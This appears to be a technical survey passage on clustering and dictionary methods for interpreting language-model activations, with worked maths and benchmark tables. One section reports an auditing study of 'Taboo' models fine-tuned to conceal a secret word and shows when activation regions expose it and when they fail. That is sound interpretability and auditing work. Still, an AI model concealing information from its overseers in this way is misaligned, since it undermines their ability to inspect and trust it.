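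3. Start at the centroid $\mu_k$ and move by $W_k z$. The $R$ columns of the matrix $W_k$, called loadings, are directions in which the cluster's members vary.
4. Add noise $\epsilon$, drawn separately for each coordinate.

In one line,

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon.$$

The noise variances form a diagonal matrix $\Psi$, which all the clusters share. The members of cluster $k$ then follow a Gaussian distribution around $\mu_k$ with covariance

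$$C_k = W_k W_k^{\top} + \Psi.$$

The first part stretches the cluster along a few directions, and the second gives it some thickness in all of them. The density of activations as a whole is the weighted sum

$$p(x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k).$$

The loadings reduce the number of parameters in the mixture. An unrestricted covariance matrix for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B has about 8.4 million free parameters, so 1,000 clusters would need roughly as many parameters as the language model itself. With $R = 10$, each cluster's loadings have only 40,960. Shafran and colleagues used this rank to train mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clusters on residual-stream activations from two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations and initialized the centroids with k-means.

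### Likelihood instead of reconstruction

Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood over a batch of $B$ activations:

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x} \log p(x).$$

The loss is low if the model gives high density to the places where activations actually occur. For a single cluster, the negative logarithm of the density is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_k)^{\top} C_k^{-1} (x-\mu_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det C_k.$$

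The first term is a squared distance from the centroid that gives less weight to deviations in directions where the cluster varies a lot. The second term grows with the cluster's volume. Without it, training could keep lowering the loss by inflating the clusters, which shrinks every weighted distance.

A reconstruction objective measures only the error that remains after the best choice of coefficients, so movement along a cluster's own directions adds no error. Suppose two clusters have centroids at (0, 0) and (100, 0), and both vary along the horizontal axis. Local PCA reconstructs the point (100, 0) perfectly from either cluster, so reconstruction error can't be used to assign the point to one of them. But if each cluster has a standard deviation of 3 along that axis, the point's density under the first is practically zero. Ghahramani and Hinton criticise PCA for not defining a proper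 density, since it treats all positions along its directions as equally good.

The likelihood also gives less weight to errors in noisier coordinates, whereas squared error weights all coordinates equally. For example, the likelihood penalises an unexplained deviation of 1 in a coordinate with a noise variance of 100 as much as a deviation of 0.1 in a coordinate with a variance of 1. Like standardisation, this reduces the influence of dominant coordinates but depends on the coordinate system, because $\Psi$ is diagonal.

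A likelihood-based model of activations doesn't have to include clusters. For example, *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fitted a diffusion model to a billion activations.

### Assignment by probability

Once the mixture is trained, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that activation $x$ came from cluster $k$, known as the cluster's responsibility for it:

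$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}.$$

Suppose two clusters in a plane have equal mixture weights and a noise variance of 1 in each coordinate. Cluster A has its centroid at (0, 0) and one loading, (3, 0), so its variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Cluster B has its centroid at (7, 0) and a loading of zero, so its variance is 1 in every direction. In the table, the score is the scaled squared distance plus $\log\det C_k$, where $\log\det C_k$ is 2.3 for A and 0 for B. The cluster with the lower score is more probable.

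| Activation | Distance to A, B | Scaled squared distance | Score | Responsibility of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4, 3 | 1.6, 9 | 3.9, 9 | 93% |
| (5, 0) | 5, 2 | 2.5, 4 | 4.8, 4 | 40% |
| (12, 0) | 12, 5 | 14.4, 25 | 16.7, 25 | 98% |

All three points are nearer to B's centroid, so k-means would assign them all to B. The mixture assigns (4, 0) to A, because a deviation of 4 is ordinary for a cluster as long as A, while a deviation of 3 is large for one as compact as B. At (5, 0) the scaled distance to A is still smaller, but A spreads its probability over a larger area, so the mixture assigns the point to B. The assignment also depends on the mixture weights. If B were 20 times as common as A, (4, 0) would go to B too.

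B's region is a vertical strip from about 4.8 to 10.7, and A's region is everything on both sides of it. K-means can't produce a split region like A's, because its regions are Voronoi cells.

Each cluster therefore has its own similarity measure, whereas whitening uses one measure for all clusters. Ghahramani and Hinton argue that the clusters and their directions should be fitted together because the directions that matter can differ between clusters, and the measure affects how well separated two clusters look. If every loading were zero, the noise equal in all coordinates and the mixture weights equal, the most probable cluster would be the one with the nearest centroid, as in k-means.

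Training uses the same responsibilities. At a minimum of the loss, each centroid is the average of all the activations, weighted by the cluster's responsibility for each one. This is a soft version of the k-means update. Ghahramani and Hinton fitted the model with expectation-maximisation, which resembles Lloyd's algorithm. It computes the responsibilities and factors, then solves linear equations for the parameters, and repeats. Shafran and colleagues used gradient descent instead.

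### A centroid and an offset

The mixture describes an activation by its cluster and by its position within that cluster. The position is the expected value of the factors,

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1} W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}(x - \mu_k),$$

and the local offset is $W_k \hat z_k$. For (4, 0) in cluster A, the formula gives $\hat z = 3 \times 4 / (1 + 9) = 1.2$ and an offset of (3.6, 0). PCA would have given the full (4, 0). The offset falls slightly short because part of any deviation is probably noise.

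If several clusters share the responsibility, the reconstruction is the responsibility-weighted average of each cluster's centroid plus its offset. The mixture can therefore be seen as a dictionary of $K(1 + R)$ vectors. With 8,000 clusters and 10 loadings each, it has 88,000 vectors, of which 11 are active when one cluster takes nearly all the responsibility. Each cluster always uses the same 11, whereas an SAE can combine its entries freely. Shafran and colleagues count the description as only two parts, the centroid and the offset, and their annotators found both interpretable far more often than the active entries of SAEs.

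They treat the offset as one part because the individual loadings are arbitrary. For any rotation $Q$ of the factors,

$$(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^{\top} = W_k W_k^{\top},$$

so $W_k$ and $W_k Q$ give every activation the same density. The loadings (3, 0) and (0, 1), for example, are equivalent to (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71). The data determine the subspace that the loadings span and how far the cluster extends in it, but not which axes to read. One could always choose the axes of greatest variance, but that is a convention, and nothing guarantees that those axes carry separate meanings. The sparsity of an SAE, by contrast, gives its individual directions a special status.

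### *National* and film genres

Two clusters from Llama-3.1-8B show what a centroid and loadings can represent. To interpret them, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation partway to the centroid, or added a loading to it, and recorded which next tokens became more likely.

| Change | *National* cluster | Film-genre cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the centroid | *Association*, *Institute*, *Museum* | *thriller*, *horror*, *sitcom* |
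| First loading | *Register*, *Historic* | *fantasy*, *tale*, *RPG* |
| Second loading | *League*, *Football*, *Hockey* | *sitcom*, *television*, *series* |
| Third loading | *Commission*, *Committee*, *Congress* | *detective*, *espionage*, *spy* |

The *National* cluster is narrow because its members share a token, and its subspace separates the contexts in which the word appears. The film cluster is broad and covers many words on one theme. A narrow cluster in Gemma-2-2B for the word *developing* has loadings for developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. In all three clusters, a centroid alone would capture the general topic but lose the distinctions within it.

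These are selected examples, and Shafran and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence because of the rotation problem. Another training run could produce the same subspace with loadings that mix football with committees.

A single cluster is flat, but some concepts lie on curved surfaces, such as the colours Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) explains that a mixture can cover a curved surface with many locally linear pieces. Neighbouring clusters should then have related meanings. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare 670 clusters with their three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the clusters, at least one neighbour shared the cluster's theme, and for 20% all three did. They give no figure for randomly chosen clusters, so we can't tell whether these rates are high.

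### Locating a known variable

A stricter test is whether the parts of a description correspond to something the language model uses. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this by running the model on one prompt, replacing part of its activation with the same part from a second prompt, and checking whether the output changes as it should.

Shafran and colleagues used two of its tasks. RAVEL tests facts about cities. Swapping the part that encodes the continent should change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" but not the answers to questions about language and country. Half the prompts ask about the swapped attribute, so a swap with no effect scores about 50%. MCQA uses multiple-choice questions, and the target is the position of the correct option. If the second prompt's answer is in third place, the model should give the letter that labels the third option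 in the first prompt. The score averages results over three kinds of prompt pair, which change the position, the letters or both. A swap with no effect gives the right answer only when the position stays the same, so it should score about 33%.

PCA, SAEs and the mixture learn their parts without labels, and a trained mask then selects the parts to swap. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) trains such a mask on the raw coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn a subspace for the variable. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best layer. The whole-activation column is only a rough guide because it comes from *MIB*, whose MCQA figures for PCA and DBM on Gemma are two or three points higher than those Shafran and colleagues list.

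| Task | Whole activation | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
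| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCQA | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks and DBM on five of them, and it did slightly better than DAS on continents. On MCQA it did little better than swapping the whole activation, and on Llama it did worse than PCA.

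The comparison with SAEs is uneven because the SAEs were public, general-purpose dictionaries, while Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own training data. They used 25 or 50 clusters for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best settings. The MCQA training set has only about 300 examples, so many of its clusters probably held only a few activations.

### How much the clustering contributes

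Two ablations help separate the effects of the clusters and the subspaces. In the first, on Gemma, the mask could choose only centroids. The RAVEL scores barely changed (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country), but MCQA fell from 80% to 39%. In the second, a single factor analyzer of the same rank replaced the mixture, leaving one subspace and no clusters. It matched the mixture on RAVEL and scored about 35% on MCQA in both models.

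On RAVEL, then, knowing which of a few dozen groups a city's activation belongs to is as useful as knowing its position in one shared subspace of 10 or 20 dimensions. A method without clusters beats SAEs by as much as the mixture does, so the mixture's lead on this task can't be evidence for clustering.

On MCQA, centroids alone and a single factor analyser both scored close to the 33% expected from a swap with no effect, while the full mixture reached 80% on Gemma. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for local structure. But rank may explain much of the difference, because the single factor analyser had only 25 or 50 directions in total, while the mixture had that many in each cluster. PCA, which also has no clusters, scored 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama when the mask could choose among all its components.

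DAS also shows that the answer's position fits in a single small subspace shared by all the prompts. *MIB* gave it one subspace of 16 dimensions, and it scored above 90% in both models. A factor analyser of rank 25 or 50 misses this subspace, presumably because other properties account for more of the correlation between coordinates. Clustering first may help by removing the large differences between groups, so that the position becomes one of the main sources of variation left within each. In that case, clusters would help find the position without labels, but this wouldn't show that the model stores it cluster by cluster. A single factor analyser with several hundred factors would be a fairer control.

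### Steering

Steering means changing activations during generation to push the text towards a concept. Shafran and colleagues steered with centroids by moving the activation a fraction $\alpha$ of the way:

$$x \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu_k.$$

For SAEs, they added a positive or negative multiple of the entry's direction. They tested 250 random centroids or entries at each layer on the prompt "I think that", trying 15 strengths with eight completions at each strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the completions from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched a description of the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength.

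On Gemma, the median score for centroids was roughly double that for SAEs. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. In most settings, centroids also beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that steers along the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Centroids scored higher than SAEs because their outputs matched the concept more closely, though the outputs were somewhat less fluent. In Gemma's later layer, fluency averaged 0.85 to 0.90 for the mixtures and 1.00 for SAEs. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, outperformed all the unsupervised methods.

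In a smaller test on Gemma, steering by interpolating towards the centroid gave the mixture an average score of 0.24, while adding the centroid gave 0.12. SAEs scored 0.177 by interpolation and 0.195 by addition. A centroid seems to work better as a location than as a direction to add, which fits the reading of entries as points. However, these averages are low on a scale that runs to 2, and the mixture's lead over SAEs is much smaller than in the main test, where its median was double theirs.

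The main comparison used only the centroids, so it gives no evidence about the subspaces. It also left out plain k-means centroids, which might have done just as well. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the centroids from that of the subspaces. It compared ten methods on concepts with many members, such as animals and countries, by steering with points sampled from each method's representation. Subspaces with their own centre steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, and much of the advantage came from the centre rather than the directions. No method consistently beat prompting. *Through the LENS* (2026) also reports the mixture's advantage over SAEs in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, with 1,024 to 16,384 clusters and 5 to 20 loadings.

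### Sums and unfamiliar activations

The responsibilities can spread over several clusters, but the spread represents uncertainty about which cluster produced the activation, not the presence of several at once. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) makes this objection in a study of image models, where an adapted mixture's reconstruction score levelled off near 0.47. If *rouge* is the sum of a colour and a language, the mixture still treats it as coming from one cluster. That cluster's subspace can describe how its members differ, but it has no built-in connection to the subspace for *bleu* or *red*, so the model may have to learn the same distinction many times.

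Shafran and colleagues also point out that the mixture models the activations it was trained on, and an activation from a rare or unseen region is still assigned to an existing cluster, even if none describes it well. Adding clusters improves coverage of the training data but doesn't guarantee coverage outside it. Responsibilities don't show when the fit is poor, because they always add up to one. In the two-cluster example, the point (100, 0) belongs to A with near certainty, although it lies more than 30 standard deviations from the centre. The density $p(x)$ would show the poor fit, so anyone using the clusters on new kinds of text should check it alongside the assignment.

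## Using observed activations as dictionary entries

A dictionary can use some of the observed activations as its entries and describe the rest by comparison with them. Each such entry, called an exemplar, comes with the text and token that produced it. K-means, mixtures of factor analyzers and SAEs instead compute their entries, so an entry is rarely an activation that the language model has produced.

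One argument for exemplars is that a mean can fall in a region where the model never produces activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, colour activations lie on a bowl-like surface, and the average of all the hues falls in the hollow of the bowl, where it represents no colour. This argument is weaker for a tight cluster, whose mean is close to its members.

Rumbelow describes a further problem with methods that read the activations once, from a stream too large to store. These methods usually keep a running mean for each cluster and update it with every new member. Each update changes which later activations join the cluster. Rumbelow found that this often produced huge clusters that drifted towards the global mean and absorbed most of the stream.

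A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that activations have length one and that any two activations of some broad kind have a cosine of $c$, because they share one component and otherwise differ in unrelated ways. The mean of $n$ of them then has a cosine with any further one of

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/n}}.$$

For $c = 0.2$, this cosine is 0.2 for a single activation, 0.32 for the mean of four and 0.44 for the mean of 100. If joining a cluster requires a cosine of at least 0.3, no two of these activations are close enough to join each other, but once a cluster contains four of them, all the rest are close enough to its mean to join. As they join, the mean becomes more generic, so still more activations meet the threshold. K-means is less prone to this because it starts with $K$ competing entries and reassigns every activation in each round.

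### How Exemplar Partitioning works

Exemplar Partitioning never moves an entry. It uses leader clustering, a one-pass method from the 1970s, in four steps:

1. Centre each activation and rescale it to length one, so that only angles matter.
2. Measure the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, between pairs of activations in each batch of a calibration sample. Find the $p$-th percentile of the distances in each batch, and average these percentiles to get the threshold $\theta_p$.
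3. Compare each activation in the stream with the existing exemplars. If the nearest one is within $\theta_p$, the activation joins its region.
4. Otherwise, make the activation the exemplar of a new region.

The user's main choice is $p$, which is roughly the percentage of random pairs of activations that are close enough for one to join a region founded by the other. A smaller $p$ gives more regions and makes them tighter. Even a fairly small $p$ can let dissimilar activations into the same region. An earlier version of Rumbelow's paper gives a threshold of 0.874 for $p = 10$ at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so an activation could join a region while pointing 83 degrees away from its exemplar. Percentiles adjust for the typical distances in each layer, but the number of regions and how specific they are can still differ between layers with the same $p$.

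Six activations in a plane are enough to illustrate the rule. Centring and rescaling leave only their directions, which the table gives as angles. The threshold is 30 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.134. Six of the 15 pairs are closer than that, so the threshold corresponds to $p = 40$.

| Order | Direction | Nearest exemplar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | None yet | Becomes exemplar A |
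| 2 | 32° | A, 22° away | Joins A |
| 3 | 50° | A, 40° away | Becomes exemplar B |
| 4 | 35° | B, 15° away | Joins B |
| 5 | 120° | B, 70° away | Becomes exemplar C |
| 6 | 95° | C, 25° away | Joins C |

With running means, the first two activations would have moved their cluster's entry to 21°. The activation at 50° would then have been 29° away and joined that cluster, leaving two clusters instead of three. But with exemplars, the result depends on the order in which activations arrive. If the activation at 35° had come first, those at 10°, 32° and 50° would all have joined its cluster.

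The activation at 32° joined A before B existed, although it is closer to B. The finished dictionary would assign a new activation at 32° to B, because it uses the nearest exemplar. The method's stored member counts and region means therefore include some activations that lie outside the final boundaries.

Leader clustering doesn't minimise a loss or require choosing $K$ in advance. It adds exemplars to the dictionary until a whole batch produces no new ones. This guarantees that exemplars are more than $\theta_p$ apart and that each activation is within $\theta_p$ of an exemplar once the method has processed it. K-means guarantees neither, and can leave a rare activation far from every centroid if that lowers the total squared error. Leader clustering instead adds an entry for every isolated activation, however rare. Its exemplars also give higher reconstruction error than centroids would,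 because an exemplar is rarely the centroid of its region.

Once the dictionary is complete, every activation belongs to one region, even if it is further than $\theta_p$ from the exemplar. The method can also list the few nearest exemplars or return the distances to all of them. Rumbelow compared these options on prompts such as "40 (blue) red", using three colours and a dictionary with three regions. The nearest region always matched the last colour, the second-nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the absent colour. The distances preserve information that a single assignment loses. However, an activation near two exemplars is not necessarily their sum, so the list of neighbours isn't a decomposition in the way an SAE code is.

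Building a dictionary takes little compute because it needs no gradient descent. For layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it, using $p = 1$ took 3.6 million tokens and produced 5,796 regions. The comparable SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, used 4 billion tokens each, about 1,100 times as many. The ratio of total compute may differ, since Exemplar Partitioning compares each activation with every exemplar.

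### Detecting concepts on AxBench

The AxBench benchmark tests, among other things, how well a method can distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Its 500 concepts come from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope entries, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept.

Rumbelow ran the test at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, using a single region to detect each concept. A text's score for a region is the highest cosine between any of the text's token activations and the region's representative, which is either the exemplar or the mean of the members rescaled to length one. For each concept, Rumbelow scored the training texts against every region, kept the region that best separated texts with the concept from those without it, and evaluated only that region on the test texts.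 The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| $p$ | Regions | AUROC, region means | AUROC, exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | **0.937** | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The best SAE baseline, SAE-A, scored 0.911. It applies the same selection rule to about 16,000 Gemma Scope entries, so the two methods use labels in the same way. Using the SAE entry whose description supplied the concept, without searching, scored 0.755. Supervised methods that fit a new direction for each concept did slightly better than regions: a linear probe and difference-in-means both scored 0.946, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.965. The first version of Rumbelow's paper reported 0.881 for $p = 1$, which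 would put Exemplar Partitioning behind SAE-A, but the current version reports 0.937 instead.

The headline score is slightly inflated because it is the best of ten configurations on the test texts. Still, region means beat SAE-A at four of the five thresholds, even though the concepts came from SAE entries, which should have helped the SAE if anything. However, the two dictionaries were learned from different text, because Rumbelow had to use the Pile, a public corpus, instead of Gemma's own training data.

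A more serious limitation is that a supervised bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a text contains, scored 0.931 on AxBench. Most of these concepts are evidently easy to detect from vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that regions capture anything more abstract than word use.

Tyagi, a reader who commented on the method, notes that choosing the best region for each concept shows that a good region exists, but not that a typical region is good. Tyagi would also rather measure how often region membership itself gives the right answer, since membership is binary, unlike AUROC. The scoring rule strengthens this objection because it uses a token's cosine with the region's representative and ignores the boundaries, so a token can give a text a high score for one region while belonging to another. The test therefore treats region means as directions, much as SAE-A treats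 SAE entries, and doesn't test whether the regions work as discrete clusters.

Tyagi also worries that a concept may be split across regions. One region might hold activations for happiness with sunshine, and another might hold activations for happiness with tasty food. Either could separate happy texts from sad ones, but neither would contain all the activations that express happiness. However, the model itself may represent the two kinds of happiness separately, in which case the split would be accurate.

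### Why means detect better than exemplars

Region means beat exemplars at every threshold, even though a mean may be a vector the model never produces. A detector only needs a higher cosine with activations that express the concept than with others, and averaging helps because it partly cancels out what is peculiar to each activation's token and text. In the model above, with $c = 0.2$, switching from one member to the mean of 100 raises the cosine with other members from 0.2 to 0.44, while the cosine with unrelated activations stays around zero. Averaging is dangerous during construction because a running mean can change which activations join a region, but this is no longer a risk once the regions are fixed.

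Exemplars may also represent their regions unusually poorly. An activation becomes an exemplar because no existing exemplar is close to it, so the rule favours activations far from the rest, and the first member of a region may not be near its centre.

Neither explanation accounts for the pattern in the table. Exemplars should be at the greatest disadvantage in loose regions, where members differ most from one another, yet the gap is largest at $p = 1$ and small at both $p = 0.5$ and $p = 8$. Some of the variation could be due to chance, because each dictionary comes from a single ordering of the stream. The practical compromise is to use exemplars to draw the boundaries of regions and means to represent their members, which Exemplar Partitioning allows because it stores both.

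### Finding hidden words

Rumbelow also tested whether regions can be used to find information that a model has learned to conceal. The test used 21 "Taboo" models, each fine-tuned to hide a different secret word. Rumbelow gave each model and its base model the same prompts, and collected activations at two positions just before the reply. Regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the base model were candidates for holding the secret word. Rumbelow then decoded each candidate into the vocabulary tokens that it matches best.

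In 19 of the 21 models, at least one candidate was recognizably related to the secret. In 17 of those 19, the secret was among the top four tokens, often first. For *book*, the readout included *novels*, and for *song* it included *musicians* and *singers*. The method failed for *rock* and *salt*, and checking six other layers didn't help.

The figure of 19 relies on knowing the secret, because Rumbelow looked for it when picking the best candidate from each list. Building the lists doesn't require it. A stricter rule uses only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the fine-tuned model, and counts a success if either has the secret among its top four tokens. This rule succeeds for 13 models. It misses *cat*, *chair*, *cloud* and *blue*, whose regions are readable but further down the list. The region for *cloud* had only five members, compared with 295 for *clock*.

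Auditing an unknown model would be harder still, as another of Rumbelow's tests shows. A second model had to guess the secret, with or without the tokens from the top-ranked region. The tokens helped for *gold*, *smile* and *moon* but hurt for *chair*, where they were words like *Sure* and *OK*, and for *flag*, where the guesser often chose *banner*. The secret's rank also depends on the layer; for *gold*, it was first at layers 32 and 36 but below 89,000th at layer 40.

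These results show that a region can isolate a difference between two models without labels, though a person may have to read dozens of regions to find it. Rumbelow also used region means to change how Gemma and Llama models respond to harmful requests, which suggests that some regions reflect distinctions that affect the models' behaviour.

### ITDA: several exemplars at once

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) also fills its dictionary with observed activations, but it describes each activation as a weighted sum of several entries. ITDA starts with a small dictionary, for example of common activations, and processes new activations in batches. It reconstructs each one by matching pursuit, the greedy search that K-SVD also uses, with a fixed number of active entries. If the squared error is above a threshold $\tau$, ITDA rescales the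 activation to length one and adds it to the dictionary. As in Exemplar Partitioning, the threshold determines the dictionary's size, although Leask and colleagues cropped the dictionaries to a fixed size for some comparisons.

With one active entry, the rule is almost the same as leader clustering. If the activation $x$ has length one and $d$ is the best-matching entry, the squared error is

$$1 - \cos^2(x, d).$$

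Setting $\tau = 0.25$ then adds every activation that is more than 30 degrees from the line through its nearest entry. For the six activations in the table, this produces the same three exemplars as before. The only difference is that an activation and its exact opposite can share an entry, because matching pursuit allows negative coefficients.

Allowing more active entries changes which activations count as new. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next activation is (0.8, 0.6). It is 37 degrees from the nearer entry, so leader clustering with a 30-degree threshold would start a new region. ITDA with two active entries reconstructs it exactly and adds no entry. Similarly, if activations are sums of parts such as color and language, ITDA does not need an entry for *rouge* once it has *red*, *bleu* and *blue*. Adding *red* to *bleu* and subtracting *blue* cancels the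 blue and English parts and leaves red and French. Each entry still represents a combination of a color and a language, though.

Some negative coefficients are less meaningful because they only correct an overshoot from an earlier step of matching pursuit. For example, with entries (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (1, 2), matching pursuit first chooses (0.6, 0.8) with a coefficient of 2.2, which leaves a residual of (−0.32, 0.24). It then uses (1, 0) with a coefficient of −0.32 to correct the overshoot. The squared error falls from 5 to 0.16 and then to about 0.06. This fits Leask and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-70B, where large positive coefficients were interpretable, small ones of either sign were hard to interpret, and large negative ones were extremely rare.

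Matching pursuit suits a dictionary of raw activations, which can contain near-duplicates. Once it selects one of two near-duplicates, the other can explain almost none of the remaining error. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts matching pursuit with TopK, which chooses all its active entries at once and so could choose both. Because the error falls with each step, one can also change the number of active entries after training, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes for SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder.

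### Cost and accuracy of ITDA

ITDA needs about 1% of the training time and data of an SAE. On GPT-2 small, an ITDA dictionary took 8 minutes to train on average, compared with 2 to 8 hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer GPU, using a million activations they had already collected. At the time, public SAEs covered models of up to 27 billion parameters.

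To measure accuracy, Leask and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model and recorded how much its predictions worsened. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than basic ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did much worse than the available SAEs. More data would not have closed the gap, because ITDA had already reached its best performance with 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs were trained on hundreds of millions. ITDA also scored below newer SAEs on interpretability tests, though Leask and colleagues doubt that these tests are reliable for a method with negative coefficients. They recommend ITDA for very large models or projects that need many dictionaries, not as a general replacement for SAEs.

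The poor result on Gemma probably comes from the entries, not from matching pursuit. DB-KSVD also uses matching pursuit on Gemma-2-2B but learns its entries, and it roughly matched newer SAEs on most measures. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder reconstruct Gemma-2-2B's activations better than the ordinary SAEs in the comparison, though they are worse at predicting concepts from a few entries and take much longer to train. An observed activation is a mixture of whatever was active at that token, and a sum of such mixtures can easily include parts that the target lacks. ITDA's formula also lacks the constant offset of an SAE decoder, so the entries have to supply the component that all activations share.

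Each entry can be labelled with its source text, but the label can mislead. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, an entry taken from the word *surprising* responded to expressions of surprise and amazement. Leask and colleagues describe another entry, taken from the token *a* in a text about homework, that best matched inputs about helping students with homework. Readers couldn't have told from the label alone whether the token or the context mattered. When ITDA decomposed an activation from a patent for a camera system, the largest coefficient went to a passage on electronic imaging, but the fifth-largest went to a passage about labour pains that contained the same phrase, "information on". The same caution applies to the exemplars in Exemplar Partitioning, since one source text can't show what the members of a region have in common.

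The source text is more clearly useful for comparing models. Vectors from two models have unrelated coordinates, but the tokens that supplied them can be matched directly. Leask and colleagues measured the similarity of two ITDA dictionaries as the number of source tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either. They used this to match layers between copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts, and it identified the corresponding layer 88% of the time for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium. The best earlier method, which compares activations with a fixed random set of reference inputs, was correct 87% and 78% of the time. Rumbelow similarly matches regions between models by taking the prompt behind an exemplar in one model, finding the region it falls into in the other, and checking that the prompt behind the second region's exemplar falls into the first region.

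## Batches, initialisation and training schedule

Lloyd's algorithm processes every activation before it updates any dictionary entry. With 100 million activations and 32,000 entries, one assignment step takes 3.2 trillion distance calculations, so large dictionaries are usually trained on small random batches. The objective stays the same, but the batch size, the starting entries and the training schedule influence which clusters result.

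### Mini-batch k-means

Sculley (2010), in *Web-Scale K-Means Clustering*, introduced the standard batched version. It starts each entry at a randomly chosen data point and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of $B$ activations at random.
2. Find the nearest entry for each activation, keeping all the entries still.
3. Go through the batch one activation at a time. For an activation $x$ with nearest entry $d$, add one to that entry's running count $n$ and update

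$$d \leftarrow \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right) d + \tfrac{1}{n}\, x.$$

With a learning rate of $1/n$, each entry is the average of every activation it has received. An entry that receives 4, 2 and 6 moves to 4, then 3, then 4. The first activation replaces the starting position entirely, while the thousandth moves the entry only a thousandth of the way towards it. Frequently used entries therefore settle early, while rarely used ones can still move a long way late in training.

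In mini-batch k-means, the average that defines an entry includes activations that were assigned to it earlier in training but would now be assigned to a neighbouring entry, because the entries have moved. Lloyd's algorithm reassigns every activation before each update, so it drops these activations. Mini-batch k-means keeps them in the average, where their share shrinks only as new activations are added.

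Sculley tested the method on 781,265 documents with 3, 10 and 50 clusters and batches of 1,000. It came close to the best error of full-data k-means and ran several orders of magnitude faster. It also ended with a much lower error than a version that updates after every example. These dictionaries were small, though, and even with 50 clusters a batch of 1,000 has an average of 20 examples per cluster. A dictionary of 32,000 entries would need batches of 640,000 to match that.

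Tang and Monteleoni (2017), in *Convergence Rate of Stochastic k-means*, proved that under general conditions stochastic k-means approaches a local optimum at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ steps, even if the learning rate doesn't shrink to zero. According to *Mini-batch k-means terminates within O(d/ε) iterations* (2023), the mini-batch algorithm stops if the batches are large enough. The solution still depends on the starting entries, because k-means has many local optima.

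Vector quantisation often uses a moving average instead, which gradually forgets old members. For each entry it tracks a count $N$ and a sum $M$. If a batch brings $n$ members that add up to $s$, the update is

$$N \leftarrow \gamma N + (1-\gamma)\,n, \qquad M \leftarrow \gamma M + (1-\gamma)\,s, \qquad d = M/N.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a batch loses half its influence after about seven more batches. *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) shows that this amounts to a separate learning rate for each entry, which is lower when a batch contains fewer of that entry's members than usual.

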